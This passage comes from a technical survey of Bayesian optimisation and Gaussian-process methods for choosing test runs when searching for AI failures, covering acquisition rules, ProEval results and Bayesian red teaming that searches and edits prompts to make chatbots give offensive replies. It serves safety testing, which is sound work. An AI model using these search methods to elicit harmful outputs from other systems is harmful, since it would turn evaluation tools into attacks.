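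Another option is to keep the whole embedding and fit one length-scale per dimension. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* to search for prompts that make chatbots produce offensive replies. They start from 50 random runs, far fewer than the number of length-scales, so at first the fit depends heavily on the software's prior assumptions about them. This matters less to them than it would to most testers, because their searches can use 20,000 runs. The surrogate becomes slow with that many runs, so they fit it to at most 1,000 completed ones, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. A tester limited to 60 runs will probably do better with a handful of dimensions.

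### Trust regions

Ngo and colleagues keep all the dimensions but model only small parts of the space closely. Their goal, level set estimation, is the same task as mapping a failure region. The method maintains several boxes, called trust regions, and repeats these steps:

1. Fit a separate Gaussian process to the runs in and just around each box.
2. Move the center of each box to the point inside it where the predicted score is closest to the threshold.
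3. Enlarge the box if the threshold lies near the middle of the plausible scores inside it, and shrink it otherwise.
4. Discard any box whose volume has fallen below half its starting value. Start a new one where a Gaussian process fitted to all the runs leaves the most doubt about which side of the threshold the score is on.
5. Choose the next run inside the boxes, again where there is the most doubt.

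For step 3, let l and u be the lowest and highest plausible scores in the box, counting β standard deviations either side of the prediction, and let h be the threshold. The penalty is

penalty = Φ(β |l + u − 2h| / (u − l))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the main experiments, the volume is then multiplied by 2 / (1 + exp(8 × penalty − 6)), up to a maximum size. Take h = 0.5 and β = 2. If the plausible scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, the penalty is 0.5 and the volume grows by 76%. If they run from 0 to 0.4, the penalty is 0.999 and the volume falls to 24% of what it was, so a new box would go at once.

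In 100 dimensions, halving a box's volume shortens each side by only 0.7%, so much of the benefit there probably comes from moving and replacing boxes rather than resizing them. In one ablation experiment, starting new boxes at random places made the results significantly worse on problems with very many dimensions, which fits this explanation.

Ngo and colleagues tested the method on eight problems with 10 to 1,000 dimensions, including car-body design, and it was at least as accurate as the competing methods on most of them. On the two 1,000-dimensional problems, the single Gaussian process found almost none of the region above the threshold. The slowest search with trust regions took 16.5 hours of computing. That is long for a surrogate, but only about as long as one Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra.

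None of the eight problems involved text. Few points in a box in embedding space correspond to a prompt in the pool, so a tester would probably have to define each region as one prompt and its nearest neighbors. Ngo and colleagues also shift the scores so that the surrogate's prior mean equals the threshold, which makes an untested area count as undecided instead of safe. This step carries over directly to prompts.

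### Three ways to describe a test item

ProEval offers three descriptions of a test item, and they need very different amounts of past data.

*Raw prompt features* are a fixed embedding of the item, computed from the item alone. Huang and colleagues apply a Matérn kernel to this embedding. In a small comparison with 50 runs on one model and one question set, the error in the estimated failure rate depended on the encoder, ranging from 0.043 with the best of four to 0.090 with the smallest. Adding an embedding of the model's written reasoning sometimes helped. But the tester has to run the model to get that reasoning, so using it saves money only when grading the answer is the expensive part.

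*Tuned prompt features* come from passing the same embedding through a small neural network. Huang and colleagues train the network, together with the kernel settings, to make other models' past scores as probable as possible under the Gaussian process. Two prompts with similar wording can then be far apart if earlier models handled them differently. The past scores don't have to cover the items in the new test, but they must come from related items.

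*Score features* ignore the text entirely and describe an item by how earlier models scored on it. If m earlier models scored y₁(x), …, yₘ(x) on item x, with average ȳ(x), the features are

φ(x) = [y₁(x) − ȳ(x), …, yₘ(x) − ȳ(x)] / √(m − 1)

The kernel is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′), which is the sample covariance of the two items' scores across the earlier models. The prior mean is the average ȳ(x).

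This invented example has four earlier models, with failures scored as 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. A new model fails item A.

| Item | Earlier models' scores | Prediction before the run | Prediction after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The failure on A raises the prediction for B because one of the models that failed A also failed B. It lowers the prediction for C, which the other two models failed. The prediction for D stays at 0, with a standard deviation of 0, whatever the new model does, so a surrogate built this way never gives a reason to test D.

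Score features also avoid having too many dimensions. The entries for each item sum to zero, so 15 earlier models give at most 14 independent directions. Without noise, 14 well-chosen runs would determine the prediction for every item in the benchmark, however long. The predictions could still be wrong if the new model fails in a pattern that no mixture of the earlier models' results can reproduce.

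The three descriptions compare as follows:

| Description | Data needed | Can it describe a newly written item? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt features | The item itself | Yes |
| Tuned prompt features | The item, plus other models' results on related items | Yes |
| Score features | Several earlier models' results on exactly the same items | No |

Score features suit a standard benchmark such as Unfinished-Bench, where 12 models have already attempted the same tasks. Huang and colleagues point out that developers are also well placed to use them, since they test many versions of a model on the same items during training. For a test as expensive as Zero Energy, collecting past results would usually cost far more than the surrogate could save.

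The earlier models also have to resemble the new one. Huang and colleagues group models by their results on other benchmarks, use only the earlier models in the new model's group, and make no estimate if the group has fewer than three members. In one of their experiments, a badly chosen pair of earlier models made the error up to 100 times larger.

### Describing capabilities, and adding a cheap score

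An input can represent a whole capability, such as solving linear equations, instead of a single prompt. For *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities and write about 109 problems for each capability. Each run tests a model on all the problems for one capability, and the score is the share it solves. An encoder turns the capability's name, area and description into 512 numbers, and a further step reduces these to two, which a Gaussian process can handle with very few runs.

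Averaging over 109 problems keeps the noise low, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05. A safety tester could describe types of rule-breaking in the same way, though a rare failure on one kind of problem would be hard to see in the average.

For the reduction to two dimensions, Afkanpour and colleagues tried principal component analysis and t-SNE, a mapping method designed to keep each point's neighbors close. They used t-SNE for the surrogate because it separated the areas more clearly. But t-SNE has drawbacks as a kernel input. Distances between separate clusters on the map mean little, and the standard method has no formula for placing a new item, so the tester has to redraw the map whenever the pool grows.

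Lee and colleagues add a number to the embedding instead of shrinking it. The number rates how offensive the prompt itself is, and it comes from a classifier that they run on every prompt in the pool before the search. Running the classifier takes little compute compared with querying the chatbot. Because every number has its own length-scale, the fit can give the rating more weight than any single embedding dimension. Other signals that take little compute, such as a smaller model's score on the same configuration, could serve the same purpose.

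### Do nearby inputs have similar scores?

All these designs assume that configurations with similar descriptions have similar scores. Afkanpour and colleagues explicitly assume that the function from embedding to score is smooth, and cite studies in which models performed similarly on related capabilities. In their own check, capabilities from the same area of mathematics had similar embeddings and stayed close together after the reduction to two dimensions. The method needs embeddings to reflect meaning in this way, but a model could still score well on one capability and badly on its neighbor.

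The evidence for score features is more direct. Huang and colleagues found that the results of every pair of models were positively correlated on two question sets, so questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others. This supports using the earlier models' average as the prior mean, but the kernel also needs scores on particular questions to rise and fall together across models.

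As evidence for this, Huang and colleagues plot the covariances between questions, which form clear blocks. But the data come from only five models, and the plots include only the 25 questions with the highest average covariance and the 25 with the lowest, which exaggerates any structure. With five models, a question that some pass and others fail can have only 30 different patterns of results, so any large benchmark will contain many questions that match by chance.

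Lee and colleagues measured how well their low-compute rating of prompts tracks the actual scores. Across four pools of prompts, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.46, so the rating accounts for 6% to 21% of the variation in scores. Even these correlations may overstate how well the rating predicts the chatbot's behavior. The same classifier also produced the final score from the prompt and reply together, so an offensive prompt could raise the score even when the reply was harmless.

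A tester can use completed runs to check the assumption that nearby configurations get similar scores. For each pair of runs (sixty runs make 1,770 pairs), the tester computes the distance between the two configurations and half the squared difference between their scores. Averaging these half-squared differences within bands of distance gives what geostatisticians call a variogram. If close pairs differ as much as distant ones, the description of the configurations isn't helping, and a surrogate that uses it is unlikely to beat random testing. If the differences start small and level off at some distance, that distance is a reasonable guide to the length-scale. The check needs some variation in the scores, though. When 58 of the 60 runs score near 0, almost all pairs have similar scores at any distance, and the two runs that failed are too few to show a pattern.

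## Rules for choosing the next run

Acquisition rules differ in how they combine a configuration's predicted score with its standard deviation. In the formulas below, mean(x) is the predicted score at configuration x, sd(x) is the standard deviation of that prediction, and h is the failure threshold.

Most of the examples continue the two-run example, in which the office agent scored 0.1 with no documents and 0.5 with 20. The candidate pool is now the document counts 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the failure threshold is 0.6, so neither run counts as a failure.

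### Learning the whole score function

Afkanpour and colleagues describe two rules for their map of mathematical capabilities, both meant for predicting every score well, whether high or low. The first, which David MacKay analyzed in 1992, is to run the configuration whose predicted score has the largest variance. In the example, that is 50 documents, the count farthest from both runs.

This rule tends to waste runs at the edges of the pool, where a result has neighbors on only one side. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues point out in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* that it chooses many of its runs there and ends up covering the whole space. The problem gets worse with more settings. With ten numeric settings, 65% of all configurations have at least one setting within 5% of either end of its range.

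The second rule, which David Cohn published in 1996, runs the configuration that should most reduce the total variance over the pool. Let cov(x, x′) be the covariance that remains between two configurations after the runs so far:

cov(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x′)

A run at x lowers the variance at x′ by cov(x, x′)² / (variance(x) + σ²), so the rule picks the x with the largest

Σ cov(x, x′)² / (variance(x) + σ²)

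where the sum covers every x′ in the pool. The six variances in the example add up to 2.99. A run at 50 documents would remove 1.37 of that and a run at 40 would remove 1.62, because 40 has neighbors on both sides. The rule therefore picks 40. The price is more computing, since a pool of 155,200 configurations has about 24 billion pairs. A tester with a pool that large would sum over a random subset.

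Huang and colleagues use a close relative in ProEval when they want the average score and not the individual ones. Their rule picks the run that most reduces the variance of the estimated average. For a pool that matches the test distribution, the reduction is

(average of cov(x, x′) over the pool)² / (variance(x) + σ²)

The formula averages the covariances before squaring them, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

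With fixed kernel settings, none of these three rules uses the scores, so a tester can work out the whole list of runs in advance and start them all at once. But the rules also don't assign extra runs to parts of the pool where the agent has started to fail.

### Finding the worst score

A tester looking for the worst behavior needs to weigh high predictions against uncertain ones. The upper confidence bound does this by adding them:

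mean(x) + κ sd(x)

With κ = 0, the search chooses the run with the highest prediction, and with a very large κ it behaves like the largest-variance rule. In the example, it picks 40 documents with κ = 2.

Expected improvement needs no such weight. It is the average amount by which a run at x would exceed the highest score so far, counting a run that falls short as zero. With z = (mean(x) − best) / sd(x), where "best" is that highest score, the formula is

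sd(x) × (zΦ(z) + φ(z))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. At 30 documents, z = (0.298 − 0.5) / 0.794 = −0.254 and the expected improvement is 0.226, the highest in the pool. At 50 documents the standard deviation is larger, but the prediction is so low that the expected improvement is only 0.199.

If the scores are noisy, the highest one may be partly due to luck. A common fix is to use the highest predicted score among the tested configurations as "best".

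### Mapping the failure region

To find where failures begin, a tester needs runs at configurations that could fall on either side of the threshold. Bryan and colleagues proposed the straddle rule for this:

1.96 sd(x) − |mean(x) − h|

At 10 documents (input 1), the straddle value is 1.96 × 0.598 − |0.318 − 0.6| = 0.89. A positive value means that the 95% interval for the score contains the threshold, so the point is worth running. The baseline configuration, with no documents, gets −0.31, and a negative value means that the surrogate gives the point less than a 5% chance of lying on the boundary.

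*Level set estimation* also keeps a record of which configurations it has settled. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, give these steps:

1. For every undecided configuration, compute the interval mean(x) ± b × sd(x), and keep only the part that overlaps with all its earlier intervals.
2. If the whole interval lies above the threshold, allowing a small tolerance, classify the configuration as failing. If it all lies below, classify it as safe.
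3. Among the configurations still undecided, run the one with the highest ambiguity, which is the smaller of (top of the interval − h) and (h − bottom of the interval).
4. Stop when nothing is undecided.

Without the overlap in step 1, the ambiguity equals b × sd(x) − |mean(x) − h|, which is the straddle rule when b = 1.96. Gotovos and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final map is accurate to within the tolerance if the score function comes from the assumed Gaussian process. The proof relies on wide intervals. For 200 configurations and a 5% chance of error, b is 4.2 at the first step and 5.2 at the tenth, but they used b = 3 in their experiments.

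Classifications are final, which is a drawback for safety testing. If the surrogate wrongly classifies part of the pool as safe early on, the search will never run a test there that could reveal the error.

Reliability engineers arrived at a similar rule. Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, combined a Gaussian process with a large random sample from the operating distribution, which serves as the candidate pool. *Principle of AK methods*, a page of software documentation, gives the rule for any threshold. The next run is the configuration with the smallest

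U(x) = |mean(x) − h| / sd(x)

If the Gaussian process is right, the chance that x is on the wrong side of the threshold is Φ(−U). At 10 documents U is 0.47, so the agent has a 32% chance of failing there even though the surrogate predicts a pass. The search stops when every U is at least 2, so each chance of error is at most 2.3%. Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C2*, object that this depends heavily on the Gaussian assumptions. They replace the standard deviation with intervals calibrated on leave-one-out errors.

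U and the straddle rule can rank configurations very differently. For example, one configuration might have a prediction of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and another a prediction of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. U is 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The engineers' rule picks the lower U, so it would run the first, whose score the tester already knows to within a few hundredths. The straddle rule strongly favors the second, with a value of 0.68 against 0.03 for the first.

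Bryan and colleagues used a two-dimensional wave function to test a rule that ranks candidates in the same order as U. The rule kept choosing points near one spot on the boundary and hadn't classified 99% of the space correctly after 10,000 runs. The straddle rule reached 99% in 106 runs, choosing the point with the largest variance took 207, and choosing at random took 617. Their program drew new candidates at every step, so it probably always had another one almost exactly on the predicted boundary. AK-MCS uses a fixed sample, so the points near any one spot eventually run out.

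The straddle rule isn't always best either. On a function with abrupt jumps, it needed 963 runs, while a rule based on the chance of misclassification multiplied by the standard deviation needed 740.

Two other rules suit narrower purposes. The expected feasibility function averages how far the score will fall inside the band within δ of the threshold, counting scores outside the band as zero. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the run that should most enlarge the region the surrogate can confidently place above the threshold. This rule would help a tester who has to show how large a failure region is but doesn't need its exact edge.

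### The rules side by side

The rules give these values in the two-run example:

| Documents | Prediction | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound (κ = 2) | Straddle | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.000 | 0.30 | −0.31 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.60 | 0.158 | 1.51 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.495 | 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 0.298 | 0.79 | 0.226 | 1.89 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
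| 40 | 0.066 | 0.99 | 0.216 | 2.05 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.199 | 2.01 | 1.37 | 0.59 |

Expected improvement and U pick 30 documents, the upper confidence bound and the straddle rule pick 40, and largest variance picks 50. All five rules pick more than 20 documents, the point where the tester's data end and the score was still rising.

The table uses the original signal variance of 1. With the more sensible value of 0.0625, the standard deviations shrink to a quarter of their size and all four rules in the table pick 30 documents. But U rises to 2.15 at 40 documents and 2.38 at 50, so the engineers' rule would count both as safe, even though nobody has run a test with more than 20.

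The prior mean of 0 causes this. Far from all the runs, the prediction is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so U is 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4 before the tester has learned anything. Level set estimation with b = 3 would leave both counts undecided. Setting the prior mean equal to the threshold, as Ngo and colleagues do, is a more reliable fix because it makes U close to 0 far from the runs.

### Alternating three rules

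A tester who has several of these goals can alternate between rules. Bayesian safety validation, which Moss and colleagues applied to runway detection, chooses three runs in every round, one for each goal. Here p(x) is the operating distribution, t is the round number and a is a constant.

*Explore.* The first run goes to the configuration with the largest

sd(x) × p(x)^(1/at)

*Refine the boundary.* The second goes to the largest

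(mean(x)(1 − mean(x)) + 0.1 sd(x)) × p(x)^(1/at)

The prediction is a failure probability, so mean(x)(1 − mean(x)) peaks at 0.5, where the surrogate places the boundary.

*Sample the predicted region.* The method picks the third run at random. It scores each configuration by adding a small multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction, and keeps those that score at least 0.5. It then draws one of these with probability proportional to its score times p(x). If no configuration scores at least 0.5, it draws from the whole pool with probability proportional to the score alone.

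The exponent 1/(at) makes the search start with common situations and move on to rare ones. With a = 1, a configuration that is 100 times rarer than another has its value divided by 100 in the first round, by 1.6 in the tenth and by 1.05 in the hundredth.

Moss and colleagues tested each rule separately on an artificial problem with two square failure regions, using 90 runs and five random seeds:

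| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 4% | 4% |
| Refine only | 41% | 94% |
| Sample only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Boundary refinement did badly alone because it can settle on the first region it finds. Exploration alone estimated the failure probability almost as well as the full method, with an error of 4.4% against 3.6%, and five seeds are too few to conclude much from that gap. The other two rules clearly added examples of failures, since the full method found about seven times as many as exploration alone.

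### Restricting the search to probable failures

To find failures in ProEval, Huang and colleagues discard every item for which mean(x) + β sd(x) is below the threshold, then run the remaining item with the largest variance. With β = 0, the search considers only items that are at least 50% likely to fail. A larger β also includes items that are less likely to fail.

This rule spreads runs out more than expected improvement does. Once a run confirms a failure, the variance around it drops, and the search moves to a probable failure elsewhere.

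The rule can't choose a run without some predicted failures. In the two-run example, no prediction reaches 0.6, so with β = 0 the rule discards the whole pool. With β = 1 and the original signal variance, it keeps four counts and picks 50 documents, but with the smaller signal variance it again keeps none. ProEval can avoid this problem by taking its prior mean from other models' results, so that it predicts some failures before the first run. A tester with no such results needs a larger β or another rule for the first runs.

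### Avoiding repeats of one failure

Rules for finding the worst score tend to keep selecting variations of the first bad failure. Suppose the office agent has scored 0.9 with 125 documents. A neighboring count has a prediction of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives an expected improvement of 0.020. A count far from every run has a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives about 0.00001. The neighbor's expected improvement is about 2,000 times as large, so the rule will select it over the distant count, although the developer would learn almost nothing from another failure at 126 documents.

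Expected improvement is even lower for a milder failure elsewhere. If the tester were certain that a run with 40 documents would score 0.8, its expected improvement would be zero, because 0.8 doesn't beat 0.9.

Lee and colleagues, who searched for prompts that make chatbots give offensive replies, change the target to deal with both problems. They subtract a *diversity penalty* from the score:

score(x) − λ × overlap(x)

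The overlap measures how many word sequences x and the prompts found so far share with one another. It can be computed without a run, so it lowers the prediction without changing the standard deviation. The method also caps each earlier score at the failure threshold when calculating the best result so far. A new failure can then count as an improvement without being worse than the old ones, as long as it is different enough. The method adjusts λ during the search to keep the failures as varied as desired.

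Shared wording is a crude measure of similarity because two prompts can exploit the same weakness in completely different words. The penalty would treat such prompts as separate discoveries.

Lee and colleagues also use a *determinantal point process* when they run several prompts at a time. This method favors batches whose table of similarities between prompts has a large determinant. For two prompts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.99 when s is 0.1 and 0.19 when s is 0.9. Near-duplicates are therefore unlikely to end up in the same batch.

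A third approach is to divide the tests into topics and choose the topic separately. Huang and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Their algorithm, UCB1, picks the topic with the highest

share of tests that failed + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of tests so far and n is the number on that topic. After 40 tests, a topic with 5 failures in 10 tests gets 0.5 + 0.86 = 1.36, and a topic with no failures in 2 tests gets 0 + 1.92 = 1.92. The second topic goes next. A topic never drops out for good, because its second term keeps growing while the search is busy elsewhere. The method can only balance the topics it has, however, so a weakness that occupies a small corner of a broad topic can still go unnoticed.

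### Choosing several runs at once

Testers who can run agents in parallel should choose runs in batches rather than wait for each result. Batches of ten would cut a search of 59 Zero Energy runs from 38 days to about four.

The ten highest-ranked configurations are often close together, so their results would largely repeat each other. Gotovos and colleagues avoid this by picking the runs in a batch one at a time. Because the variance doesn't depend on the scores, they can update the standard deviations after each pick as though the run had finished. They don't update the predictions until the whole batch is complete.

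In the two-run example, with the original signal variance, choosing the three highest straddle values as a batch would give runs with 40, 50 and 30 documents. With updating, the first two picks are still 40 and 50, but they lower the straddle value at 30 documents from 1.25 to 0.77. The value at 10 documents hardly changes, ending at 0.88, so the third run uses 10 documents and fills a gap that the simple ranking would have left.

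Gotovos and colleagues tried batches of 30 on maps of internet delays and of algae in Lake Zurich. With updating, the searches needed only slightly more runs than searches that chose one run at a time. Taking the 30 highest straddle values did significantly worse. Gotovos and colleagues also widened the intervals from 3 standard deviations to 4 for batches, to allow for out-of-date predictions.

In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) build batches for simulators whose output jumps at the boundary. They fit a classifier instead of a Gaussian process, generate many points along the predicted boundary, and run a subset spread as evenly as possible. This puts runs on stretches of the boundary that earlier batches covered poorly.

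### Accounting for cost

Runs in the same pool can differ greatly in price, since an agent that reads 200 documents uses far more tokens than one that reads ten. The usual adjustment is to divide a run's value by its expected cost. If a run costs $1 for every ten documents, a run at 40 documents would reduce total variance by 1.62 for $4, or 0.41 per dollar. A run at 10 documents would reduce it by 0.46 for $1, so the cheaper run now goes first.

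Dividing a rule's score by the cost of the run only works if the score is never negative, as with variance reduction and expected improvement. Dividing a straddle value of −0.2 by a high cost brings it closer to zero, which makes an expensive run look better. Dividing by cost also steers the search away from long tests. If the agent fails mainly after hours of work or hundreds of documents, a cost-weighted search will be slow to find those failures, so a tester should reserve part of the budget for long runs.

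The tester must also choose how many attempts to run per configuration, since more attempts give a less noisy score but use more resources. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues) gives a rule for this choice. The rule reduces variance only among configurations that could still have the worst score or are still unclassified, and it has a guarantee for cases where the tester can choose between noise levels that require different amounts of resources.

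In *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation*, Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell (2025) cover the space with a grid, split the cells near the threshold, and take more samples per point in the smaller cells. Under typical assumptions, halving a cell's width requires 16 times as many samples at each point, so 30 attempts would become 480. That is too many for an agent test, but the principle still applies. A few attempts are enough where the prediction is far from the threshold, and extra attempts should go to configurations close to it.

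Published methods for language models mostly treat every run as equally expensive. Huang and colleagues list accounting for the different costs of generating and grading answers as future work.

### Writing new tests

All these rules choose from a fixed pool, so they can't find a failure that no configuration in the pool would trigger. One solution is to have a language model write new tests based on the surrogate's picks. Huang and colleagues do this in a loop:

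1. Use the ProEval rule to find the items in the pool that rank highest. These are probable failures, and the tester doesn't have to run them.
2. Give them to a language model as examples, with the explanation that they probably make the target model fail. Ask it to work out what they have in common and write a new, harder test.
3. Run the new test on the target model.
4. Add the result to the surrogate and return to step 1.

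The new tests tend to copy the subject matter of the examples. If the examples are arithmetic problems about counting apples, the language model writes more of the same. Huang and colleagues therefore have a second version in which UCB1 first chooses a topic, and the instructions ask for the same kind of difficulty within that topic. For the office agent, the surrogate might pick several scenarios in which a manager urgently demands a customer list, and the language model might carry the urgency over to a scenario about a software outage.

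The surrogate has to represent newly created tests, which rules out score features. Each new test also needs a correct answer or a reliable grader. Huang and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that the language model that wrote them had answered 90% correctly.

Lee and colleagues make smaller changes, replacing individual words in prompts from the pool. Even a few replacements per prompt create far too many candidates to rank, so they use two Gaussian processes. They use one to choose a prompt, by predicting the worst score that any edited version of it could reach, and the other to choose the edit, by predicting the scores of particular edited versions. A language model trained to fill in missing words suggests the replacements, which helps keep the sentences natural.

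Small edits keep the new tests close to prompts for which the surrogate already has data, so its predictions should be more reliable than for an entirely new scenario. That closeness also makes the tests less likely to uncover a kind of failure that the original pool doesn't contain. With either method, the share of tests that fail doesn't measure how often failures occur in real use. A tester who wants that figure still needs audit runs chosen at random rather than by the surrogate.

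## Savings measured on language models

ProEval, which Huang and colleagues published in April 2026, directly measures how many runs a surrogate can save when searching for a language model's failures. In each run, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one question from either StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, or GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A wrong answer counted as a failure.

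### ProEval on a fixed pool

ProEval chose 100 questions from each set with the rule described above, which discards questions unlikely to produce a failure and runs the remaining question with the largest variance. The baseline drew its 100 questions at random.

| Question set | Method | Share of chosen questions that failed | Runs to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ProEval, raw prompt features | 48.0% | 3.0 |
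| StrategyQA | ProEval, tuned prompt features | 46.0% | 4.0 |
| StrategyQA | Random | 17.3% | 9.3 |
| GSM8K | ProEval, raw prompt features | 30.0% | 4.0 |
| GSM8K | ProEval, tuned prompt features | 28.0% | 4.0 |
| GSM8K | Random | 7.0% | 11.7 |

Surrogates save many runs when a tester wants many failures. Random testing would need about 277 runs on StrategyQA and 429 on GSM8K to find as many failures as the better variant found in 100. A tester who needs only one failure saves about six runs on StrategyQA and eight on GSM8K.

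Even the figure of six may be too high. If 17.3% of random questions fail, the first failure should appear after 5.8 runs on average, not the reported 9.3. Huang and colleagues report ten repetitions, but every failure rate and every count of runs to first failure in the same comparison ends in .0, .3 or .7, as averages of three whole numbers would. Three repetitions are far too few to estimate the time to first failure reliably. The failure rates are more reliable, since a gap of 30 percentage points on StrategyQA is much larger than chance could explain.

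A bigger problem is that Huang and colleagues compare the fixed-pool search only with random selection. ProEval starts from other models' past results, which random selection ignores. A tester with those results could skip the surrogate and run the questions that the other models failed most often. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of the surrogate from the value of the past results.

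Failures were also common in both sets. Random testing found one within a dozen runs, so these results are weak evidence about systems that fail in 1% or 0.1% of configurations, where a surrogate can help most. The failures are mistakes in reasoning, and ProEval used safety data sets only to estimate average performance.

### Tests written by a language model

Huang and colleagues also measured how well a language model writes new tests based on the surrogate's picks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 100 questions per search for five target models. The guided columns below give the range across three variants. One variant shows the generator probable failures, and the other two also assign it a topic. The unguided baseline prompts the same generator for a question of the right type without giving it examples.

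| Target model | StrategyQA style, guided | StrategyQA style, unguided | GSM8K style, guided | GSM8K style, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.2–67.8% | 20.5% | 55.1–70.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 42.1–45.3% | 15.2% | 40.2–50.6% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0–40.3% | 30.3% | 20.7–31.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.1–24.6% | 8.3% | 18.7–25.2% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 15.4–18.9% | 5.1% | 15.3–20.5% | 3.2% |

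On GPT-5, the strongest of the five models, the best guided variant found 3.7 times as many failures as the unguided generator on one set and 6.4 times as many on the other.

Huang and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat unguided generation on all five targets, but their figures contain an exception. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote StrategyQA-style questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, unguided generation reached 30.3% and one guided variant only 26.0%. The 30.3% is probably the anomaly. It is higher than the unguided rate for Gemma 3 27B, which did far worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guided tests. With five other models as generators, the unguided rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was between 6.5% and 15.1%, and every guided variant did much better. Still, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the pairing on which Huang and colleagues ran their full set of controls.

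The most useful of those controls gives the generator randomly drawn examples instead of the surrogate's picks. On StrategyQA-style questions, 22.3% of the resulting tests produced a failure, compared with 40.3% for the matching guided variant. On math questions, the figures were 6.3% and 27.7%. This is the paper's best evidence that the surrogate's choices matter. However, the math comparison is flawed because the control's prompt omits the guided prompt's instruction to copy the reasoning pattern of the examples. The control's StrategyQA prompt includes that instruction, so the 18-point gap there is the cleaner measure.

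Some failures on generated tests are caused by flawed questions rather than by the target model. Huang and colleagues print five math questions as examples of failures that guided generation found, and no model can really pass two of them because they have no valid answer. In one, a contestant answers 15 trivia questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would require 11.25 right answers. In the other, two clues about a character's age conflict, with one implying 25.5 years and the other about 13.3.

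In the hand check of 80 generated questions, eight had a wrong reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five of those and so passed, gave a different wrong answer on two, and was right on one, though with flawed reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that the true failure rate is higher than the one they report. That may hold for the 80 questions as a whole, but the sample mixes guided and unguided ones. Guided questions are more complicated and therefore easier to get wrong, so bad questions could still account for part of the gap between the two groups. A safety tester would face the same problem if a generated scenario gave the agent no way to obey the rule.

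### Bayesian red teaming and a tougher baseline

Lee and colleagues ran an earlier and much larger experiment, using a method they called Bayesian red teaming to search for prompts that make chatbots give offensive replies. Their results date from 2023 and their main target, BlenderBot-3B, is tiny by current standards, so the failure rates are out of date. The comparison between methods is still useful because it includes a baseline that ProEval's fixed-pool search lacks.

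That baseline ranks the whole pool by the classifier's rating of how offensive each prompt is, then runs the prompts at the top. It has no surrogate and does not use the replies to choose prompts. Each method had 20,000 queries per pool, and the table gives the share that produced an offensive reply.

| Pool (number of prompts) | Random | Surrogate | Classifier ranking | Surrogate with the rating as an input |
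|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom (1 million) | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Written by the model OPT-66B (500,000) | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues (116,000) | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

On the Bloom pool, the plain surrogate found far more failures than random testing, about 2,060 compared with about 160. But the classifier ranking did better than the plain surrogate on three of the five pools, and on the OPT-66B pool it found more than three times as many failures as the surrogate.

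Two of the close results are less informative than they seem, because the searches were running out of failures to find. If 2.8% of the 63,000 Empathetic Dialogues prompts fail, the pool contains about 1,760 failures, and no method could have scored above 8.8% with 20,000 queries. The surrogate found about 1,400 failures, four fifths of the total. The corresponding limit for ConvAI2 is 6.4%. The limits are less restrictive for the two pools written by language models, where the results were mixed. The surrogate won on Bloom, where the classifier's rating had its weakest correlation with the final score, but lost badly on OPT-66B, where the correlation was strongest.

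The classifier had an advantage in these tests because it also graded the prompt and reply together. To make the search harder, Lee and colleagues removed every prompt that the classifier rated offensive and searched the rest. On the filtered Bloom pool, random testing found failures in 0.6% of queries, the classifier ranking in 3.1%, and the surrogate with the rating as an input in 6.4%. On filtered ConvAI2, the classifier ranking and the surrogate both found failures in 3.4% of queries. The rating therefore helped somewhat to predict failures even among prompts that looked harmless, though part of this effect may still come from using the same classifier as the grader.

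The ranking backfired in another experiment. Lee and colleagues had GPT-3 continue 10,000 prompts chosen from 100,000 and used a different classifier, which scored toxicity.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Profane continuations |
|---|---|---|
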